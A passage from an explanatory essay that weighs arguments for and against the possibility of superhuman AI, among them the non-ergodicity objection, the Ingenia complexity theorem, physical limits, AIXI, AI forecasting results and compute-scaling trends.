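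AI training selects a model for its low average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees a similar error on new examples only if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because people keep creating new contexts and intentions, so a model that does well on past data is not guaranteed to do well in the future.

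They are right that success isn't guaranteed, and engineers worry about this too. For example, a program that detects fraud may start to fail when criminals change their methods. But a machine could still succeed without a guarantee. The gamble also supports the argument less than it seems to. Wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe the whole game. Someone who recorded the multipliers instead of the wealth would see an ergodic series of coin tosses and could learn everything about the game from past data.

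So whether the past is a good guide depends partly on which quantity a learner tracks. Landgrebe and Smith's definition allows for this, since it calls a process non-ergodic only "with respect to an observable". They warn that the simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. But their argument then requires that such systems have no steadier quantity to find, which does not follow from the mathematics of ergodicity.

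A common objection to Landgrebe and Smith's thesis is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. The second claim is a version of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they accept that thought is physical, but they reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that simulating a brain would require the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They argue that nobody could measure all that. Even a perfect simulation, they say, would reproduce only one possible history of one brain and could not predict an open-ended world.

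The point about measurement is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but the point about a single history is much weaker. A living brain also has only one history, and it copes with an open-ended world it cannot predict. A simulated brain that coped equally well would be just as intelligent.

This reply also changes the kind of impossibility Landgrebe and Smith are defending. They say they claim only that people cannot obtain the knowledge of a complex system's behaviour, not that the behaviour is "uncomputable once known". Rapaport (2023), who works at the same university as Smith, had found the same weakness in the book's first edition. His paper, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, separates a "logical cannot", meaning that no method could ever exist, from an "epistemic cannot", meaning that nobody yet knows one. The book asserts the first but gives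 evidence for the second. It surveys existing kinds of mathematics and AI, then cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen. Turing's proof about the halting problem, by contrast, covers every possible program.

The 2026 essay does not fix this problem. Its authors refer to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models and do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required. They may be right, but this is a prediction about future mathematicians, and people before Newton and Leibniz could have made a similar one about calculus.

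Rapaport also doubts that AI needs such complete models. The book sets a standard of exactness that no human meets. Its standard for self-driving cars, for instance, is the reliability of a mathematical proof, whereas most people would settle for cars that have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People have to act on partial models of the world, which leave out nearly everything, because a creature that tried to take everything in would be too overwhelmed to act.

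A machine also does not have to copy the brain to surpass it. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith insist in their book that emulating the human brain is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. He compares this to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Chess programs beat every human player without modeling anyone's brain, and Bostrom and Google DeepMind define superintelligence by how well a system performs, not by whether it thinks as people do. Landgrebe and Smith reply that any machine, whether or not it resembles a brain, has to act in a world full of complex systems, so past data will be an unreliable guide.

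But people also face non-ergodic processes, and everything they know comes from past experience or, through evolution, from their ancestors' experience. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. That seems to overstate what people can do. A doctor who meets a new disease reasons from older ones, after years of training, and is often wrong at first.

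If the brain does have some special way of handling novelty, a materialist has to regard it as a physical mechanism and explain why only living things could have it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody can model the mechanism. But evolution produced it without modelling anything, so intelligence can be produced without a mathematical account of it. AI training also produces abilities that engineers cannot fully explain. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, which may be a reason to expect that building such a machine would be slow or expensive, but not to think it impossible.

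The essay makes one testable prediction, which is that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, because any new proof is such a sequence, and AI has produced new proofs. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and so is not the open-ended kind of environment they mean. That would be fair, and it suggests that their argument is most plausible in business, diplomacy or war, where other people react to whatever a machine does and the record of the past may therefore mislead it. How well machines can manage in these settings is a question for experiment. Much of the essay criticises the tests that AI companies use to show progress, but Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty tests do not prove AGI impossible.

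### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Lucas and Penrose deny that thinking is computation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that it is, but argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that machine learning could not produce human-level thinking in any realistic amount of time. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they offer a formal proof.

The proof belongs to complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. For an intractable problem, the number of steps may double each time *n* increases by one. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, but 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰, and a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years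 to finish.

Researchers usually treat a problem as intractable if it is NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that researchers began to rely on this test in the 1970s, after they found that many problems they already thought intractable were linked in this way. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

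Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and has nearly every advantage. She can draw perfect, error-free samples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

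Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would be human-like, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complicated, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If ten out of a thousand possible replies to a question were human-like, guessing would succeed 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program would have to do only slightly better. She does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

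To show that this modest task is intractable, the proof connects it with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples, each made up of a string of *n* bits and a label of 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size predicts them noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to decide which. This is hard because a hidden rule can produce labels that look random to anyone who does not know it, much as an encrypted message looks random without the key. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is intractable, given the usual assumptions.

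The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, set *K* equal to *k*, and run *M* on the samples.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Do this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

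When a perfect program exists, *M* must eventually produce a program that beats a coin toss. When no perfect program exists, *M* cannot do this, because no program of that size beats a coin toss. The procedure therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude that human-level AI is possible in principle but that nobody can achieve it in practice by learning from data. On their view, any system that companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but goes wrong in an exponentially large number of situations. More computing power would hardly help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. If each extra bit in the description of a situation doubled the compute required, that growth would let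 engineers handle descriptions only about three bits longer each year.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 2. The strings and labels in the puzzle may have nothing to do with people, so a method that learned human behaviour quickly might be useless on them, and the procedure would then fail without any contradiction. For the proof to work, *M* has to succeed on every distribution of data that a computer can sample quickly, which the paper's appendix assumes. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

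Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to sorting images into bright and dark ones, depending on whether their average intensity is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof uses no facts about human beings, so replacing "human behaviour" with the labels "bright" and "dark" leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones, even though this is easy to learn because it only takes averaging the pixels. The same substitution would also imply that machines cannot feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images, but neural networks have been doing so since 2012.

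Results about the hardest cases of a problem often have little bearing on the cases people care about. Finding the shortest route through a list of towns is NP-hard in general, yet Rapaport notes that people can solve some versions of it. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical relevance to the limits of AI or human ability, because its results mostly concern fully general solutions. That is too strong, since a proof that human behaviour in particular was hard to learn would matter a great deal, though the Ingenia theorem does not prove this.

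To repair the argument, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this behaviour, with all its structure, is hard to learn. People mostly speak grammatically, and chess players mostly make legal moves, so a learning method suited to such patterns could succeed where a blind search would fail. One possible repair starts from the fact that people with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including some that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy replies that the written working is also behaviour, and that learning may become much easier if the data include it. Most of these algorithms also probably already exist as computer code that a machine could learn from. A child could not work out a scrambling rule from examples either, so failing to do so would not show that a machine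 falls short of human intelligence.

Van Rooij has emphasised that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows plenty of data that no human would produce, such as strings that break every rule of grammar. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his reply in 2026. That year, Van Rooij and Guest still treated the theorem as established and did not address the objection about arbitrary data. Radboud University, where both work, reported that they were extending their criticism to the automation of science. Their concerns that relying on AI could trap researchers in existing theories and erode their skills are reasonable whether or not the proof is sound.

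In his later taxonomy, Guerzhoy gives a reason to doubt that producing a human-level mind is intractable for every physical process, meaning that none could do it in a feasible amount of time. The Earth has already produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them was intractable, then either the usual assumptions of complexity theory are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument does not refute the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not work by sampling human behaviour, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-level thought.

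AI-by-Learning also differs from superintelligence in its goal. Ingenia may use any method, but her program succeeds only if it does what people would do. A program that gave the right answer wherever people give a wrong one would fail her test, though it would be closer to superintelligence than one that passed. Developers already train some systems on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where the aim is to be correct rather than humanlike.

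### Which sense of "impossible" each argument supports

If the Lucas–Penrose argument were sound, mathematics and logic would make it impossible for a digital computer to have all of human mathematical insight. This is the second of the five senses of "impossible" set out earlier. The argument would not rule out a machine based on Penrose's unknown physics, or a digital computer that surpassed people at nearly everything else.

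Landgrebe and Smith also claim that AGI is impossible in the mathematical sense. A sound proof that no model of intelligence could be adequate would establish this. It would cover much more than Lucas's argument does, since it would apply to conversation, planning and practical skill as well as mathematics. But their evidence supports only the mildest sense of impossibility, that nobody can build AGI soon or by methods now known. A government might reasonably rely on that for a few years, but not indefinitely.

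If the Ingenia theorem applied to human behaviour, it would prove that human-level AI is possible but needs more compute than humanity could gather. Costs could not plausibly fall fast enough to offset the exponential growth in the compute needed. Even then, the theorem would apply only to machines that learn to behave as people do.

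## Physical and mathematical limits above the human level

Even if machines can match human thought, they might not be able to go much further. Brains might already be close to a physical or mathematical limit, or the tasks people care about might leave little room for improvement.

### Energy and speed

Erasing information always takes some energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is

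1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that power, Landauer's limit would allow about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second.

Nobody knows how much computation the brain does, because nobody knows which details of its chemistry matter to thought. Joe Carlsmith reviewed the estimates in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed. One such operation usually erases many bits. If each erased a thousand, the brain's 20 watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 7,000 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. If the brain does far more computation than he thought likely, it could be close to the limit, in which case a machine could not be much more efficient.

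But a machine can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a single bit. Even at that low efficiency, a gigawatt would run about 1.4 million of these chips, not counting the power for cooling. More operations do not guarantee better thinking, but energy is very unlikely to limit machines to the human level.

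Brains are also slow compared with computers. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while chips switch billions of times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. At 100 metres a second, a signal takes a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in that time, so a machine 200 kilometres across could pass messages from end to end about as quickly as a brain does. Brains partly make up for their slowness by having billions of neurons work at once, but computers can work in parallel too.

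Genewein and colleagues add several advantages that grow with more compute. An AI system can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and engineers can copy it along with everything it has learned, which is impossible with a human expert. Genewein and colleagues also mention a possible disadvantage, raised by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He argues that because people take in and give out information slowly, they have to form deep, compact models of the world. A machine that can take in whole libraries is under less pressure to do so. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions, but they are not sure that this is enough.

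### What the human brain proves

The human brain is evidence that the limit on intelligence lies above the human level. It evolved under tight restrictions, through changes that helped our ancestors leave surviving children. A baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the brain already uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy. The brain had to be made of living cells, and each generation had to survive with the brain it had, so evolution could only modify the existing design. Engineers face none of these restrictions. It would be a strange coincidence if the most intelligent design that physics permits also met all of them.

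This existence argument is strong, but it does not show how much higher the limit is. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, but elephants are not more intelligent than people, so extra size alone does not produce greater intelligence. Returns may diminish quickly, so that a brain with ten times the resources would be only slightly more intelligent. Some evidence points the other way. People whose brains are similar in size and power use differ enormously in mathematical ability, so small differences in design or training apparently matter a great deal.

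The argument also doesn't show that superintelligence would be easy to build. People could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, even if it failed on a trillion others, so our existence is poor evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. If Penrose is right about the brain's physics, the argument may not apply to digital computers.

### AIXI, a maximum that no computer can reach

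The theoretical maximum of intelligence mentioned earlier is an imaginary agent called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. It is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(*A*) = Σₑ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾ *V*(*A*, *e*)

Here *e* is an environment, a computable set of rules for what an agent observes and what reward it gets after each action. *V*(*A*, *e*) is the total reward agent *A* can expect in that environment, and *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over every computable environment. An environment with a 20-bit program counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much as one with a 30-bit program. This weighting is a precise form of the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

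AIXI would work as follows:

1. Treat every program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about the world, and give shorter programs more weight.
2. After each observation, reduce the weight of the programs that predicted it badly.
3. For every possible course of action, work out the average future reward across all the programs, using the current weights.
4. Take the first step of the best course, observe what happens, and repeat.

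No computer could ever finish working out the weights, because the list of programs is infinite and some of them run forever without producing a prediction. Turing's proof about the halting problem means that no general method can identify those programs in advance.

Practical versions have to give something up. Hutter described one that considers only programs up to a length of *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps. Each decision then takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps. A limit of 100 bits, roughly a dozen letters of text, already allows about 10³⁰ programs. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a version that needed far less computation and learned to play simple games, including a cut-down Pac-Man. It considered only predictors that use a limited stretch of recent history, so it could not learn any pattern that depended on events further back. It planned by sampling possible futures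 instead of checking them all.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model to predict text may be another rough approximation of AIXI. The approximation loses AIXI's guarantee of being the best on average, and current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The researchers call the theoretical case for taking today's methods all the way to superintelligence "neither complete nor conclusive".

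AIXI's guarantee is only an average over all environments, so a specialised program can beat it at a particular task. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, though theorists have since tried to fix this. The theory behind AIXI does not establish where people fall on the scale. But it gives the human level no special place, so anyone who expects machines to stop there needs some other reason.

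### Limits that apply to everyone

A superintelligence would still be unable to do many things. Genewein and colleagues list limits from physics, the pace of real events, the difficulty of manipulating matter, incomplete knowledge, hard computations and logic. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of more formal results, including one by the physicist David Wolpert that says, roughly, that nothing inside the universe can model the whole of it.

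That survey includes Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every conceivable learning problem is equally likely. By that measure, a scientist learns no better than a mouse or someone who guesses at random. These theorems don't rule out superintelligence because, like the Ingenia theorem, they don't account for the regularities of the real world, which some learners are much better at finding than others.

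The other limits are real, but they constrain people too. Finding out whether a drug helps patients live five years longer takes five years, unless a simulation becomes good enough to replace the trial. A more intelligent researcher cannot shorten the trial, but might choose the right drug on the first attempt when other researchers would need three. Slow experiments may also delay AI research itself, which affects how soon superintelligence could arrive more than how capable it could be.

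Hard computations are similar. Chess programs beat every human player, even though nobody has worked out perfect play and perhaps nobody ever will, because the number of possible games is astronomical.

Some systems are also hard to predict. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days. A superintelligence would face the same limit. It might still forecast better than meteorologists within it, and it could be far better at deciding what to do when the forecast is uncertain.

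These limits rule out omniscience, but not a machine that does much better than people at nearly everything, because people are far from most of the limits. Genewein and colleagues also warn that general limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Someone can therefore believe in superintelligence and still reasonably doubt much of what its enthusiasts promise.

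### Does "super" need a single scale?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Like Kaplan, they argue that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, and they add that it is not well defined, especially in comparisons between species. If they are right, it is unclear what a machine would have to exceed to count as superintelligent.

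Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) supports part of this. It shows that if critics can choose any mix of tasks, the lowest average they can give an agent is its score on its worst task, so an agent with a serious weakness can't be general under every mix. But people fail this test too, since they are very bad at large-scale arithmetic, and Majumdar says that human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks.

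Comparing two agents does not require a scale of intelligence. If a machine does better than people at every task, its average score is higher however the tasks are weighted. It can also have a higher average despite a few weaknesses. For example, if the machine scores 0.9 on most tasks and 0.2 on the rest, while people score 0.6 on everything, the machine's average is higher unless its weak tasks make up more than about 43 per cent of the mix. People could reasonably disagree about whether a machine that was brilliant at half of human work and useless at the other half was more capable than humans overall, but there would be no such doubt about a machine that met Bostrom's or Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

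AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the same point with a joke from a 2017 paper on "super-sized machines". Size has no single scale either, since height, weight and volume can rank things differently. It is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply with their view that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They think people gain power from their tools, including AI, so the proper comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that this credits every improvement in AI to the people using it, and that in chess the human partner had stopped adding anything by about 2013. People may still add something in other fields, but a machine could be superintelligent whether or not they do.

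### How much room is there above the best forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but expect few real-world tasks to be like that. They argue that much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is irreducible because events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the best possible performance.

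A little algebra shows what irreducible error means. The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on the forecaster. If *q* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22. Skill makes so little difference here that luck can easily hide it.

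However, *q* usually depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks like a 70 per cent chance to a well-read outsider might look like 95 per cent to someone who understood the voters better. The second term would then fall from 0.21 to less than 0.05. Whether human forecasters are close to the limit depends on how much useful information they are missing, which cannot be calculated from a formula.

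The forecasting platform Metaculus has been comparing AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026 both groups answered 99 questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on other questions and scored the two teams against each other. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

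| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots closed nearly the whole gap in about a year. But as of December 2026 they have not pulled ahead in this comparison, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds. The best individual professionals still do better than the bots. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot.

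The results fit two explanations. The bots should level off at about zero if people are already near the limit, and should pass zero and keep climbing if they are not. Two seasons close to zero cannot settle which explanation is right, because the margin of error in the spring was more than three points either way. A few more seasons might, especially if the bots reached a clear lead of five or ten points.

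Other evidence is mixed. In May 2026, *AI is not normal technology* quoted a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI would match superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, by mid-2027. In July, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI probably already had on ForecastBench, the Institute's own test. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reported, from a small sample, that language models had not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market prices supplied with some of the questions. A tie on those questions may mean only that humans and machines both stayed close to the market price.

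In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much forecasting can still improve. Daniel Reeves, who argues for a plateau, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on sports and film revenues. Alexander answers that sports leagues try to keep matches unpredictable. He calculates that professionals on Metaculus improve on blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did on sport.

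Alexander then imagines that a market gives an event a 50 per cent chance and the event happens. By analogy with past improvements in forecasting and chess, he guesses that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 per cent. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent. The analogies are loose, as he admits, but the range is a useful correction to both sides, because an improvement of that size would be a real advantage to anyone making thousands of decisions but would still be far from clairvoyance.

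The evidence on persuasion is thinner. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, by then a fairly old model, was more persuasive than its human opponent in most one-to-one debates when it had personal information about the other person. The experiment barely tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because those opponents were not trained persuaders, and changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

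Even if they are right that humans are already near the limit in both skills, that would not establish a general limit. According to *AI is not normal technology*, accuracy in predicting protein structures had stuck at about 40 per cent before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90. A machine that only matches the best forecasters can still be much faster and cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer, so a government with an equally accurate machine could consult it on every decision.

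## The proposed paths to superintelligence

Even if no law of physics or mathematics limits machines to human-level intelligence, someone still has to find a way to exceed it. Bostrom's 2014 book described five possible paths. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online summary of the book, lists them as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (copying a brain into a computer), biological improvement of people, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Genewein and colleagues list four paths: scaling, new AI methods, large groups of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

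| Path | Bostrom, 2014 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Only as "brute force", one of several ways to build AI | Yes |
| New AI methods | Yes, including methods borrowed from the brain | Yes |
| Groups and organisations | Yes, mainly of people | Yes, of AI agents |
| Recursive self-improvement | As a way for a modest AI to become a powerful one | Yes, as a path of its own |
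| Whole brain emulation | Yes | No |
| Biological enhancement | Yes | No |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Yes, but he thought them unlikely to work | No |

The lists differ partly because Bostrom considered how people might reach superintelligence from the world of 2014, while Genewein and colleagues start from AGI. They also differ because AI has since advanced far beyond the alternatives. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, written soon after the book, Bostrom thought several paths would work eventually but did not know which would get there first. He hoped that programmers would work AI out mathematically from first principles, because they would then understand what they had built. He thought brute computing force less desirable, since it could succeed without that understanding, but companies have taken a path much closer to it.

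### Scaling

Scaling relies on the trends in hardware, spending and algorithms described earlier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that together these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Hardware has improved 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending has grown 2.5-fold a year for one decade. The threefold figure for algorithms comes partly from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, has fallen at about that rate.

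The three trends multiply because companies spend more on chips, each dollar buys more compute, and better algorithms need less compute for the same result. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold over a decade. Genewein and colleagues note that some estimates of algorithmic progress are nearer sixfold a year, which would double the annual rate. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year, or about 3.4-million-fold over a decade.

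For scaling to produce superintelligence, extra compute has to keep turning into extra ability. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting the next token fell smoothly as compute grew, roughly in proportion to

*C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the error falls by about 11 per cent. A ten-billion-fold increase would cut it to about a third, if the pattern held so far beyond the range that Kaplan's team tested. That may sound like a poor return. But in the past, small falls in prediction error have accompanied large gains in ability, such as the change from writing vaguely plausible paragraphs to writing working programs. Nobody has a theory that converts a given error into a given set of abilities, so the formula cannot establish whether a third of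 today's error would be enough.

The growth in computing power could also stop. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year and chips' performance per dollar has lately improved 1.49-fold a year, which together account for the fivefold growth. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The largest training runs have outpaced the chip supply partly by lasting longer and partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, and companies cannot keep doing either indefinitely.

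Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A run that lasts more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, although companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

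The share of the world's chips that AI labs can take is also limited. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20 per cent share becomes about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. For compute to keep quadrupling while chips improve 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. The industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, and at that rate spending would rise from $1 trillion to about $20 trillion a year in three years, nearly a fifth of the world economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

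Electricity leads to a similar result. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling every year, it would pass 450 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States. A gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit the money long before they know what the next generation of models can do.

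Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will also run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can write more, but a model that learns repeatedly from unfiltered AI output tends to get worse. A more promising method is to let a model use a lot of compute on a hard problem, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on those. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess in a similar way, by learning from games against itself. The method works best where a computer can tell whether an answer is right, as in chess or mathematics, and is much harder to apply to diplomacy.

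Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If AI spending as a whole is growing at that rate, and the other trends hold, effective compute is growing about eightfold a year, not far below Genewein and colleagues' estimate. But *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported growing fear among the lenders who finance the boom. *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) described a widening divide between Microsoft, whose cash flow beat expectations, and rivals that were turning more to outside investors.

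These limits make a slowdown around the end of the decade quite likely. They do not imply a sudden stop, because even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years, and researchers could keep finding better algorithms.

### New methods

Many researchers think scaling alone will not produce superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the standard training method will not reach even AGI without additions. In that method, a model first learns to predict a huge body of text and then practises particular tasks, after which its parameters are fixed. The model can consult notes while it works, but it doesn't keep learning from experience as a new employee does.

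Yann LeCun has made a more basic criticism. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1 per cent, a 500-token answer succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. If *e* is 0.1 per cent, a 500-token answer succeeds about 61 per cent of the time, but a 5,000-token answer still succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. The argument implies that long chains of reasoning will almost always fail, however large the model is.

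The weak point of this argument is its claim that mistakes are irretrievable. Newer models write out their working, notice some of their mistakes and go back to correct them. A program that checks proofs can also reject a bad step before anything depends on it. AI has produced long and correct mathematical proofs, which would be almost impossible if every mistake were permanent. The argument is stronger where nothing shows that a mistake has occurred.

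LeCun set out an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). At its centre is a world model, a part of the system that predicts how a situation will change. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Turn what the cameras and other sensors detect into a compact description of the situation.
2. For each action under consideration, use the world model to predict the description that would follow.
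3. Score each predicted outcome by how far it falls short of the goal.
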